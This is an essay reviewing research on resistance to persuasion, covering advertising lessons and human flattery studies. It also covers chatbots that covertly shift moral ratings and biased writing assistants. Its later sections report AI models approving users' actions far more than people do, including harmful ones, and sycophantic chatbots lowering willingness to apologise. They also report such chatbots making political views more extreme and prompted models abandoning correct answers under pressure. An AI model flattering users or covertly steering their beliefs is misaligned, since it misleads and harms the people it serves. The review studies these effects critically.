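If people can't feel themselves being influenced, a chatbot should be able to change their minds without seeming especially persuasive. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this with 53 people in Hong Kong. Each person rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9, including a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. After rating each act, the person talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated it again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and, without saying so, tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. In the other four, a control chatbot talked about harmless subjects, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

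Among the 47 people who returned for a follow-up two weeks later, the ratings that the steering chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. For the 26 people who also had ratings it tried to raise, those ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 at the follow-up. The average rating hardly changed after the control conversations. Yet people found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing.

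Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence, but they inferred this from the chatbots' ratings, without asking people whether they had noticed any steering. A person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it. The ratings do show that how convincing a chatbot seems is a poor guide to how much it has swayed people. The experiment also tested hidden persuasion rather than sycophancy, because the steering chatbot pushed against people's first judgments.

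The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than the evidence for an immediate one. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the next time, even without persuasion, and the chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues therefore compared the steered ratings with control ratings that had started on the same side of the midpoint. Those control ratings did not change significantly within the session, so the immediate shift was probably real. Over the next two weeks, though, the control ratings that had started high also fell, while the steered ones stayed about the same. Some of the shift that remained after two weeks would probably have happened without the chatbot.

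AI can also influence people while they write, without arguing with them. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People who used an AI writing assistant that favoured one side were twice as likely as those without it to write a paragraph supporting that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they agreed with it.

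Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), with two experiments involving 2,582 people and subjects including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. People's attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), reported that most participants were unaware of the suggestions' influence. The researchers also told people, either before or after they wrote, that the assistant was biased. This did not reduce the shift, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

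Most people did not notice the slant, but that doesn't tell us whether the few who did shifted less. Even if they did, noticing might not be the reason. People who already disagree strongly with an assistant's suggestions are probably more likely both to spot the slant and to keep their opinion. The warnings are a better test because the researchers decided who received one. If knowing about the slant were enough to resist it, people warned before writing should have shifted less than the others.

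## An advertising experiment on feeling invulnerable

A warning can also fail because people believe it but assume it applies only to others. Sagarin, Cialdini, Rice and Serna encountered this problem when they taught students to see through misleading advertisements. They reported the experiments in *Dispelling the illusion of invulnerability* (2002), and Sagarin and Cialdini reviewed the work in a chapter of *Resistance and Persuasion*, edited by Knowles and Linn (2004).

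### A lesson on real and fake experts

The lesson was about advertisements that rely on an authority. Shoppers can't check every claim, so they often trust an expert's word, and advertisers exploit this by dressing a model as a doctor or hiring an actor who plays one. News programmes sometimes treat actors as experts too. In 2001, a CNBC host asked Martin Sheen, who played the US president in the television series *The West Wing*, for his views on presidential pardons.

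Students learned to ask whether the person in an advertisement was a real authority, and whether that person was an expert on the product. Here, an advertisement is "honest" if it passes both tests and "misleading" otherwise. By this definition, an advertisement is honest even if a real expert praises the product only for the money.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 241 Arizona State University students to read six pages about either these tests or colour and tone in advertising. Both groups saw the same example advertisements. The students then rated six new advertisements from 0 to 6 on persuasiveness, including how likely they would be to choose the brand, and on how unfairly the advertiser seemed to be manipulating people.

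Honest advertisements scored 3.69 for persuasiveness among students who had the lesson on experts and 3.24 among those who didn't. Misleading ones scored 3.36 with the lesson and 3.56 without it. The lesson raised trust in real experts more than it lowered trust in fake ones.

The students might have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, so the next experiment, with 130 students, included a disguised test. One to four days after the lesson, an assistant posing as a representative of the student newspaper visited psychology classes and asked for opinions on a new insert. Students who had taken the lesson rated an honest advertisement in the insert 2.99 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the others rated it 2.68. For a misleading advertisement, the ratings were 2.78 from students who had taken the lesson and 2.91 from the others.

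The lesson still seemed to help students tell the two kinds apart, but the evidence is weak. Only about 55 students took this test, and the result just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.050) after the researchers removed one outlier. The lesson did not make students significantly more resistant to misleading advertisements in this experiment, either immediately or later.

Perhaps the students agreed that such advertisements fool other people but not them. The researchers asked 888 students how much television advertisements affected them, and another 900 how much such advertisements affected the average student at the university. On a scale where 0 meant "very strongly", 3 "somewhat" and 6 "hardly at all", the average ratings were 3.56 for themselves and 2.88 for the average student. This is a third-person effect, though "invulnerability" is a strong word for students who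 rated themselves fairly close to "somewhat".

### Told or shown

Telling students that they were vulnerable might not have been enough. In a 1997 study by Snyder, students overestimated their age at death by nine years, even though they knew the exercise was meant to expose their illusions about the risk of dying. Students who didn't know this overestimated by about as much.

Sagarin and colleagues therefore compared telling people with showing them. They randomly assigned 320 students to four equal groups. One group read about colour and tone, and another looked at the example advertisements without a lesson. The other two had the lesson on experts, which began with an advertisement for the online edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. The advertisement showed a man who looked like a stockbroker but did not give his name or credentials.

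Students in the "told" group read that if they had found the advertisement even somewhat convincing, it had fooled them, as such advertisements fool most people. Students in the "shown" group first rated how convincing it was and wrote down the two things about it that had most affected their rating. They then read that it had fooled them if they had rated it even "somewhat convincing", as the great majority had. The lesson also had them check whether their written reasons showed that they had noticed the stockbroker was a fake.

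Everyone then rated the persuasiveness of two new advertisements, again from 0 to 6.

| Group | Honest advertisement | Misleading advertisement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and tone | 3.31 | 3.31 | 0.00 |
| No lesson | 3.25 | 3.18 | 0.07 |
| Told | 3.58 | 3.00 | 0.58 |
| Shown | 3.66 | 2.54 | 1.12 |

The shown group rated the misleading advertisement about 0.7 points lower than the two groups that had no lesson on experts. The told group rated it about 0.25 points lower than those groups, which was not statistically significant. A direct comparison of the told and shown groups found a significant difference of 0.46 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. These two groups rated the honest advertisement almost the same.

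Students who had been shown their mistake trusted the honest advertisement more than students without the lesson did, which suggests that the lesson did not produce general distrust. They also kept paying attention to the product. The researchers varied the product features listed in the advertisements, and strong features were more persuasive than weak ones (3.43 against 3.03), with no sign that the lesson changed this. The experiment used only one honest and one misleading advertisement, so some of the result may depend on those two examples.

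### Why being fooled might help

Sagarin and Cialdini argue that people resist a message only if they think they need to, because resisting takes effort. A student who feels safe can learn to recognise a fake expert and still not bother to guard against one. Trusting a real expert takes no extra effort, which would explain why even the weaker lessons made honest advertisements more persuasive.

The ratings of manipulation fit this explanation. The shown and told groups rated the misleading advertisement as about equally manipulative (3.73 and 3.47, not a significant difference), but the shown group found it less persuasive. Both groups had recognised the trick, and being shown seems to have changed how students responded to it.

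But the researchers don't report measuring how vulnerable anyone felt after the lesson, so other explanations remain. A student who has just been caught calling a fake "somewhat convincing" may give the next advertisement a low rating to avoid being caught again. The disguised test in the earlier experiment could have checked for this, but the researchers used it only with the original lesson, so we don't know whether the extra resistance would have lasted even a day.

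The standard for being fooled was also low. "Somewhat convincing" was 1 on the scale from 0 to 6, and a student could have chosen it because the newspaper sounded useful, regardless of who recommended it. The demonstration may have persuaded some students that they were vulnerable without showing that they were.

The experiment provides even less evidence on whether people who feel hard to fool are easier to fool. Students rated their own susceptibility to television advertising in a separate survey, so nobody could compare those ratings with the effect of the misleading advertisement. The results suggest that making students feel less safe raises their resistance on average, but they don't show whether self-ratings correctly rank students by resistance.

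A later experiment tested one alternative explanation, that rating the first advertisement had simply made students think harder. In *Instilling Resistance to Scarcity Advertisement*, Coutinho and Sagarin (2007) taught first-year students to recognise misleading claims that a product was scarce. They showed some students that such advertisements had misled them. Others either only read about the tactic or also rated how convincing some advertisements were. The students shown that they had been misled were substantially more resistant to later misleading claims, which suggests that rating advertisements is not enough. This supports the original finding, though Sagarin worked on both studies and the participants were again psychology students.

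For other kinds of error, a demonstration may matter less. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* describes a lesson for high school students on causal illusions, in which people think one thing causes another when it doesn't. The lesson began by leading students into the illusion to show them they were vulnerable to it. Earlier work with adults had found that this step wasn't always necessary, but the researchers kept it, partly because students enjoyed it.

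People do seem to find such demonstrations striking. In *ImmuniFraug* (2026), undergraduates went through a simulated scam that most had expected to resist easily, and many said it had caught them off guard. Their comments suggest that they became less sure of themselves, but don't show whether they would resist a real scam any better.

Unlike flattery, the printed advertisements praised a product rather than the reader, and the students could check them against a simple rule. If a chatbot calls an essay brilliant, the user has no credentials to check and may want the claim to be true. Still, the experiment suggests that a warning about flattery might need to let users catch themselves accepting praise they hadn't earned, which would be the equivalent of the "shown" lesson. A video that researchers tested in 2026 instead showed users a chatbot validating other people.

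### When confidence makes people harder to persuade

Confidence might also help people resist. Someone who thinks "I'm hard to influence" may hold on to an opinion for that reason alone. *Individual Differences in Resistance to Persuasion* (Briñol, Tormala and colleagues, 2004) tested this idea with the Resistance to Persuasion Scale, a questionnaire on which people report, for example, whether their opinions often shift and whether they struggle to give up an idea. McGuire had found in the 1960s that some people consistently change their minds more than others across many topics, so such a scale could measure a real difference between people.

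Students read an editorial in favour of eating broccoli in one study and a foster care programme in another. Those who called themselves hard to persuade were less persuaded, but only if they had thought little about the editorial or scored low on need for cognition. Among the others, those who called themselves hard to persuade were if anything persuaded more, though the difference was not significant.

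These studies can't show that self-ratings predict resistance, because everyone read an editorial. In the regression from the first section, T is always 1, so the gap between "hard" and "easy" people is c + d, and the studies can't separate c from d. Students who called themselves hard to persuade may have been less keen on foster care programmes before they read anything. In the broccoli study, students also rated themselves after giving their opinion of the editorial, so some may have called themselves easy to persuade because they had just agreed with it. The chapter's account of the results is also contradicted by the averages in the broccoli study and by the scoring of the scale in the foster care study.

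The researchers' next experiment is more useful because they changed people's beliefs about themselves. They gave about 75 students a questionnaire full of extreme statements. To make some students feel hard to persuade, they used statements most people would reject, such as "I let anybody convince me of anything". The students then received a fake computer analysis of their answers, which described them as either resistant to influence or open to it. They then read a persuasive message and rated their attitudes on a scale where higher numbers meant more agreement.

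| Need for cognition | Told they were hard to persuade | Told they were easy to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.17 | 5.62 |
| High | 6.54 | 5.13 |

Among students with a low need for cognition, those who believed they were resistant agreed with the message less, by almost 0.9 standard deviations. Briñol and colleagues think these students used the belief as a shortcut. Among students with a high need for cognition, those who believed they were resistant agreed with the message more, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Perhaps they worried about being stubborn and tried to be open to the message.

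This is direct evidence that feeling resistant can make some people harder to persuade, but each cell of the table contains only about 19 students, so the true differences may well be much smaller. The feedback also praised the "easy" students for being flexible and open-minded, and the "hard" ones for being consistent and able to defend their views. Some students may have been trying to live up to that praise, rather than responding to how persuadable they felt.

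Sagarin and colleagues' lesson helped students tell honest advertisements from misleading ones, but thinking of oneself as hard to persuade may lead a person to reject good arguments along with bad ones. In the broccoli and foster care studies, Briñol and colleagues used both strong and weak arguments and found no sign that the role of self-rated resistance depended on the strength of the arguments.

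Briñol and colleagues also asked people how they resist. Their Bolster-Counterargue Scale measures how much people say they think of reasons for their own view or look for faults in the other side's. In two experiments, people who scored higher on either strategy agreed less with an advertisement for a department store and with a proposal for compulsory final exams. When asked to list their thoughts about the exams, people who said they bolster their own view did list more reasons for it. People may therefore know something about how they resist. But they filled in the scale after reading the message, and every group read a message, so it is again unclear whether they resisted more or had disliked the proposal from the start.

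There is better evidence that people know how changeable their opinions are. In *Individual Differences in Attitude Consistency Over Time*, people's answers to an 11-item questionnaire about how stable they think their attitudes are predicted how much those attitudes changed over time on several topics. This suggests that self-ratings have some validity for ranking people by how stable their opinions are, but stability over time is different from resistance to persuasion. An opinion can stay the same for weeks because nobody challenges it, and still change when somebody does.

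Confidence may also affect which messages people encounter. Briñol and colleagues describe research by Albarracín and Mitchell on "defensive confidence", the belief that one can defend one's own opinions. People who lacked this confidence preferred to avoid information that contradicted them, while people who had it felt less need to. Similarly, someone who is sure that compliments don't work on them may see little reason to avoid a flattering chatbot. They could then be swayed more in total, even if each compliment affected them less than it would other people.

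## Flattery that people know is insincere

Many people who say that flattery doesn't work on them mean that they can tell when a compliment is insincere. Recognizing insincerity protects them only if it stops the compliment from working. Researchers have tested this by making the insincerity obvious, or announcing it, then measuring whether the compliment still has an effect.

### Praise from a computer that couldn't judge

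In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them one of three kinds of feedback. One group received praise they believed was a real assessment of their work. Another received praise they knew was unrelated to how well they had done. The rest received generic feedback that didn't evaluate them.

People who got the empty praise felt better, thought they had performed better, and rated the interaction and the computer more highly than people who got generic feedback. They responded much like the people who believed the praise was sincere. Nass and Yen's *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* adds that people thought the flattering computer was as smart as the accurate one, even though the researchers had told them that the flattering one could not evaluate anything.

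The most important of these results is that praise changed people's opinion of their own performance, not just how much they liked the computer. But the experiment had only 41 people in three groups, or about 14 per group. With groups that small, a difference has to be about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large, for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If knowing the praise was empty had reduced its effect by half a standard deviation, the experiment would have missed this about three times out of four. It therefore gives some evidence that flattery can work on people who know it is empty, but very little evidence that knowing makes no difference.

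Fogg and Nass also concluded that flattery from computers has the same general effects as flattery from humans. They based the comparison on earlier research about human flatterers, because all the feedback in their own experiment came from a computer. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) point out that many studies of how people react to machines have no human comparison group, and that studies that include one have tended to find weaker reactions to computers.

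Later experiments gave mixed results. Eun-Ju Lee had people play a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers, and the computer praised some of them. Some of the results agreed with Fogg and Nass's, according to the abstract on the Adsets Information Weblog (2008). In two other game experiments, with 72 and 60 people, a flattering computer made players calmer, but they didn't rate it especially highly and were no more likely to accept its suggestions than players with a neutral or critical computer.

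*The more humanlike, the better?* (2010), a follow-up to Lee's game, also compared people with different thinking styles. Players followed the computer's suggestions more when it used a recorded human voice than when it used a synthetic one, but only if they were less analytical or more intuitive. The paper reported no similar link between thinking style and the effect of flattery.

A related finding from Nass's research group has failed to replicate. In 1994, the group reported that people rated a computer tutor more highly when they answered questions about it on the same computer than on an identical one next door, as if they were being polite to it. The average scores among the 20 participants were 5.6 and 4.5. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar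 suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. If so, the effect could still occur with chatbots. The original result may also have been a fluke, given how few people took part. Both experiments tested politeness, though, and people could enjoy a computer's praise without feeling any need to be polite to it.

### A shop that flattered its readers

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested whether people who dismiss flattery are still affected by it, in experiments described by their university (HKUST, 2010). Participants read a leaflet from a fictional department store that complimented their fashion sense. The leaflet's writer could not have known how they dressed, and the store obviously wanted their money. Participants overwhelmingly recognised the compliment as flattery with an ulterior motive, according to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*.

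Chan and Sengupta distinguished explicit attitudes, which people reach by thinking, from implicit attitudes, which are automatic reactions that people may not be aware of. To measure explicit attitudes, they let some participants take as long as they liked to answer questions about the leaflet and the store. To measure implicit attitudes, they gave others five seconds per question, reasoning that this left no time to correct a first reaction. The hurried participants gave much more favourable ratings. The quick ratings were also better than the considered ones at predicting whether people said they would shop at the store or join its club.

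In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. If the stores were otherwise equally attractive, about half of the participants would have picked each one without flattery. The 54% is close to that, so people who said right after reading the leaflet that the flattery had no effect could have been right about their immediate choice, but they would have been wrong about their choice three days later.

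Participants in a third experiment read bad news about the store, such as its high prices and limited range of clothes. This lowered their considered ratings but not their quick ones. Some participants had written about one of their own good qualities before they saw the leaflet, an exercise that psychologists call self-affirmation. They gave the store less favourable quick ratings than participants who had not done the exercise. Writing about something they would like to change about themselves made participants' quick ratings more favourable.

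### Two attitudes or one?

Chan and Sengupta explain their results with the dual-attitudes account developed by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues, in which a person can hold two attitudes to the same thing. Someone who reads the leaflet automatically comes to like the store, then thinks about the store's motives and forms a less favorable opinion. That opinion guides what the person says while it is fresh in their mind, but the liking remains and may guide them instead if they are hurried or some days have passed.

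Another explanation is that people hold only one attitude, a liking that they have mentally marked as wrong. When hurried, they might recall the liking before they recall that they had rejected it. A simpler explanation may also account for the coupon result. After three days, people may have remembered the flattering store better because its leaflet was unusual, and forgotten why they distrusted it. All of these explanations fit the 80% figure, and in all of them flattery that people first rejected later affects their choice.

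The quick ratings are harder to interpret than the coupon choices, because time pressure might make people rate any store more generously, whether or not it had flattered them. Chan and Sengupta's later research makes this less likely. In four experiments described by HKUST (2016), people watched a salesperson flatter another customer, and the researchers again compared quick and considered reactions. This time the quick reactions were the negative ones, apparently because the onlookers were envious. However, these experiments used a different situation and compliments that seemed sincere.

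The best-known implicit measure, the Implicit Association Test, also has problems. It infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words or pictures into pairs of categories. Han, Czellar and colleagues found that the usual version can show a change in attitude when there is good reason to think none occurred, and can miss a change that probably did occur. This criticism doesn't apply directly to five-second ratings, but it is a reason not to assume that any implicit measure reveals what people really think.

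There is also evidence that people can react to flattery with automatic suspicion. In *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, Main asked people to imagine being flattered in a shop. Those flattered before they bought anything considered the salesperson's motives and reacted badly. Main also found suspicion that was not rational. Darren Dahl, who worked with Main on a published version of this research, told UBC News that consumers have "an automatic mistrust of flattery from a salesperson". Shoppers may have learned to distrust salespeople in particular. If so, people's first reaction to flattery could depend on who gives it, and many people have had far less practice at distrusting chatbots.

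### The person flattered and the person watching

Psychologists study flattery as one kind of ingratiation, along with other things people do to be liked, such as agreeing with others and doing them favours. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) combined the results of many studies. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance and a larger one on how much they liked the ingratiator. The size of the effects depended on several things, including how transparent the attempt seemed.

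In 2003, Higgins and colleagues combined studies of ingratiation at work. Ingratiation had a correlation with outcomes such as interview and performance ratings of 0.33 in laboratory studies and 0.21 in real workplaces, or roughly 0.7 and 0.4 standard deviations. These figures cover all kinds of ingratiation, whether or not anyone saw through it, so they are evidence that ingratiation tends to work, but not that it works on people who notice it.

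In experiments Roos Vonk published in 2002, Dutch students generally liked people who complimented them, whether or not they thought the compliments were true, according to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine. Onlookers are less forgiving, and Vonk had earlier described a "slime effect", in which people become suspicious of someone who is nice to superiors. Other studies suggest that onlookers have less reason to give a flatterer the benefit of the doubt because they can't enjoy a compliment meant for someone else.

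Onlookers also judge the person who is flattered. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) found, in experiments with 4,612 people altogether, that leaders who did favours for flatterers often seemed naive, as if they had fallen for it. The onlookers may often be right, but they are guessing from the leader's behaviour, and a leader can have good reasons to promote someone who also pays compliments. The difference between watching flattery and receiving it could add to the third-person effect, because we are put off when a chatbot flatters someone else but also get pleasure when it flatters us.

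Flattery doesn't always make people like the flatterer. *Poisoned Praise* reports that powerful people sometimes discount compliments from subordinates and think worse of those who give them. A manager has an obvious reason to suspect an employee's praise, since the employee may want something in return. In these cases, seeing a possible motive seems to weaken flattery or even make it backfire. Chatbot users have no promotion to offer, and may not think to look for a motive.

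### Because it fits or because it feels good

One possible reason flattery works on people who know it is insincere is that it matches what they already believe about themselves. Most people think they are better than average at many things, so a compliment can seem accurate even when the person giving it has a selfish motive. A reader of the leaflet could think, "They only want my money, but I do dress well." The compliment would then barely change the reader's already high opinion of their own clothes, but it might improve their opinion of the store.

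The other explanation is that praise is pleasant, and the pleasure makes people like whoever gives it. Vonk prefers this explanation and told Reuters Health that flattery works "because it feels good", even if you know it may not be entirely accurate. The user in the first section who found a chatbot sycophantic but enjoyed the "dopamine hits" described something similar. This can explain a lasting effect only if the feeling persists after the person rejects the compliment. According to Sherman and Kim (2002), earlier research had shown that feelings can withstand arguments, but had not tested whether they persist when people learn that the belief behind them is false.

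Chan and Sengupta found that flattery worked better on participants who had just written about a flaw in themselves, and less well on those who had written about a good quality. This suggests that flattery works better on people who need to feel better about themselves. If it worked mainly by matching people's high opinion of themselves, the writing exercises should have had the opposite effects. But participants wrote about their personalities and the leaflet praised their clothes, so the exercises may not have changed how well the compliment matched their opinion of themselves, and both explanations remain possible.

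### What people can truthfully report

People who correctly recognize flattery can honestly believe it had no effect on them and still be wrong, because they can't observe what they would have thought or done without it.

The coupon experiment shows how common this mistake could be. Suppose that 95 out of 100 readers recognise the leaflet as flattery, and that it raises the number who choose the store's coupon three days later from 50 to 80. The leaflet then changed at least 30 people's choices. At most five of them missed the flattery, so at least 25 recognised it and were swayed anyway.

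Recognising the flattery may still have helped, since the readers who did so might have been swayed even more if they hadn't. Nor do these experiments show whether people who call themselves hard to flatter are right, because neither Fogg and Nass nor Chan and Sengupta report comparing people who rated their own resistance high with people who rated it low. When nearly everyone sees through a compliment, as they did with the leaflet, seeing through it can't explain why some people are swayed and others aren't.

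These experiments also tested only praise, which is easier to spot as sycophancy than agreement is. A leaflet that compliments a stranger's clothes is obviously flattering, but a chatbot that tells a user they were right to be angry with a friend may seem to have understood the situation. A person who is good at recognising compliments could therefore miss this kind of sycophancy.

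## Sycophantic chatbots and whom they affect

Chatbots take their users' side much more often than other people do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this in 11 AI models and ran three experiments on its effects on users. They concluded that "almost anyone" can be susceptible, which would include most people who think they are not.

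### How often chatbots agree

The researchers gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. Counting only replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned, people approved 39% of the time and the models about 87%. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. When users described harmful acts, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document, the models approved in 47% of their clear replies.

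The percentages leave out most replies to the advice requests, because those replies took no clear side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) include them in an earlier version of the article with the same title. Across all replies, the models approved about twice as often as people (25% against 12%) and disapproved about a sixth as often (3% against 19%). Much of the difference therefore comes from how rarely the models disapproved.

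These models date from 2024 and 2025, but sycophancy has persisted. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a model with no special instructions was more likely to agree than disagree with people in all 30 tasks they discussed with it.

### Advice about a conflict

In two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict from Reddit. In one, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Each person then read a reply saying either that they were in the wrong or that they weren't. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether people thought an AI or a human had written it.

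In the third experiment, people recalled a conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and another to treat them as unreasonable.

Afterwards, people rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows the average rating after an agreeing reply minus the average after a disagreeing one.

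| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects in the live chat were smaller but substantial, roughly 0.6 and 0.3 standard deviations. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read an agreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. People also rated the quality of agreeing replies 9 to 15% higher. In the first and third experiments, they trusted the agreeing chatbot 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

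These figures compare an agreeing chatbot with a critical one. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell how much the agreeing chatbot raised people's opinion of their own conduct and how much the critical one lowered it. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been in the wrong. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some users may have deserved the chatbot's support.

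The agreeing chatbot was realistic, though. When the researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue the same conversations, both models approved of the users' actions about as often as the agreeing chatbot had.

### Can it affect almost anyone?

Cheng and colleagues tested whether individual traits changed the size of the effects, and a few did. According to the article's summary, the effects also "persisted when controlling for individual traits", but that alone would not show whether people with some traits resist better.

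In the first experiment, agreement made people feel more in the right, and the effect was larger for those with a more positive attitude to AI. Each extra point on the attitude scale added 0.3 points to an average effect of about 2. In the second experiment, people who thought the adviser was more objective were swayed more on both outcomes. We can't use either result to decide whom to warn in advance, because people answered the questions about AI and the adviser after reading the reply. Being told they were right may have improved their opinion of both.

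The earlier version of the article found no significant link between attitudes to AI and feeling in the right in the live chat. A pattern in its appendix deserves more attention. In both the first experiment and the live chat, each extra point of positive attitude to AI went with an additional drop of about 0.2 points in willingness to repair the relationship. Neither result was significant after correcting for the many traits tested, but the two estimates combined are 3.7 standard errors from zero. Because nobody planned to combine them, the pattern is not yet a finding, but it is a reason to run a new test with attitudes measured beforehand.

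For the other traits, the lack of significant results is weak evidence that they make no difference. Gelman's default guess was that when a trait divides people into two equal groups, the difference between the groups is half as large as the average effect. In the live chat, the researchers would have detected a difference of that size about 60% of the time for feeling in the right, and only about 15% of the time for willingness to repair. Correcting for testing many traits would have lowered both figures.

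The traits were age, gender, race, personality, attitudes to AI, and familiarity with and use of AI. Cheng and colleagues did not ask people how hard they were to influence, so the experiments can't show whether those who claim to resist flattery are right. An average effect also can't show that nearly everyone is susceptible. An average rise of one point in how right people feel could mean that everyone moved by one point, or that half moved by two and the rest not at all. The earlier version contained the stronger claim that "anyone" can be susceptible. The results do show that agreement sways ordinary users, not only vulnerable ones.

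### Political opinions and self-image

Agreement has a similar effect on political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, people first said how much they supported a policy such as gun control and how certain they were. The researchers then randomly assigned them to different chatbots.

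Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them made their attitudes less extreme and less certain. The sycophantic chatbots also strengthened people's belief that they were better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Flattery might also raise people's ratings of their own resistance to it, which is another reason to measure those ratings before the conversation.

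People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. This fits Pronin's point that people tend to think anyone who disagrees with them is biased.

Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of one-sided facts from those of validation. Presenting only the facts that supported the user's side made attitudes more extreme and certain, while validating the user made the conversation more enjoyable. Someone who dislikes flattery may therefore dismiss a chatbot's compliments but still be swayed by its one-sided selection of facts.

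### When users notice

Distrusting a chatbot doesn't seem to be enough to resist it. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, people trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they thought an AI had written it, but agreement swayed them about as much as when they thought the writer was human. The experiment had about a 50% chance of detecting a half-point difference, so distrust may have helped a little. Someone can also distrust AI in general without noticing that a particular reply is sycophantic.

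Praise makes agreement easier to notice. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two of the chatbots adopted the user's opinion and argued for it, and two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one chatbot praised the user and the other kept a neutral, professional tone. People rated the chatbot's apparent authenticity from 1 to 7 and gave their opinion of self-driving cars before and after the conversation.

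| Chatbot | Seemed authentic | Kept or strengthened their opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Praises and agrees | 3.55 | 67.9% |
| Praises and gives both sides | 4.03 | 60.4% |
| Neutral tone and agrees | 4.09 | 72.9% |
| Neutral tone and gives both sides | 3.71 | 57.1% |

Agreeing with users made the praising chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. Sun and Wang estimate that these impressions lowered trust in the praising chatbot and raised trust in the neutral one. The estimate is indirect because they could randomise what the chatbot did but not how authentic it seemed to each person. Agreement also made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws in the replies.

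People's comments fit these ratings. Among those whose chatbot both praised and agreed with them, 26 expressed scepticism, and one called it "VERY disingenuous". A man whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone noticed the agreement, which is the behaviour a warning would describe. But he did not think it was programmed, and wrote, "I think I was making good points."

It is harder to tell whether the sceptics were swayed less. Opinions did not change significantly on average, but the average is a poor test of sycophancy. If an agreeing chatbot makes supporters of self-driving cars keener and opponents more hostile, the two shifts cancel out. A better measure, used in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, is how much a conversation widens the gap between people who initially leaned in opposite directions.

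The last column of the table comes closer to this, but it includes people whose opinion stayed the same as well as those whose opinion grew stronger. The praising, agreeing chatbot had a slightly lower figure than the neutral, agreeing one. With about 50 people per group, the difference is two or three people, which could easily be chance. Sun and Wang compared the groups with each other, but didn't compare people who voiced suspicion with those who didn't. Their experiment shows that some people notice sycophancy and think less of the chatbot for it, but it doesn't show that noticing protects their opinions.

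### More sycophancy than usual

If users could sense how sycophantic a chatbot was, they might rate it lower the more sycophantic it was. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to be objective, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no such instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the objective version ended up right on 82% of questions, the fourth version on 60%, the mildly sycophantic one on 45% and the strongly sycophantic one on 9%.

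Two hundred people then each discussed three policies, including a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction. Its respect score was 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. But neither sycophantic version's ratings differed significantly from the ordinary one's. People may not have noticed the extra sycophancy, or may not have minded it, partly because the ordinary version was already very agreeable and because a discussion of opinions gives people few chances to catch a chatbot agreeing with a plain error.

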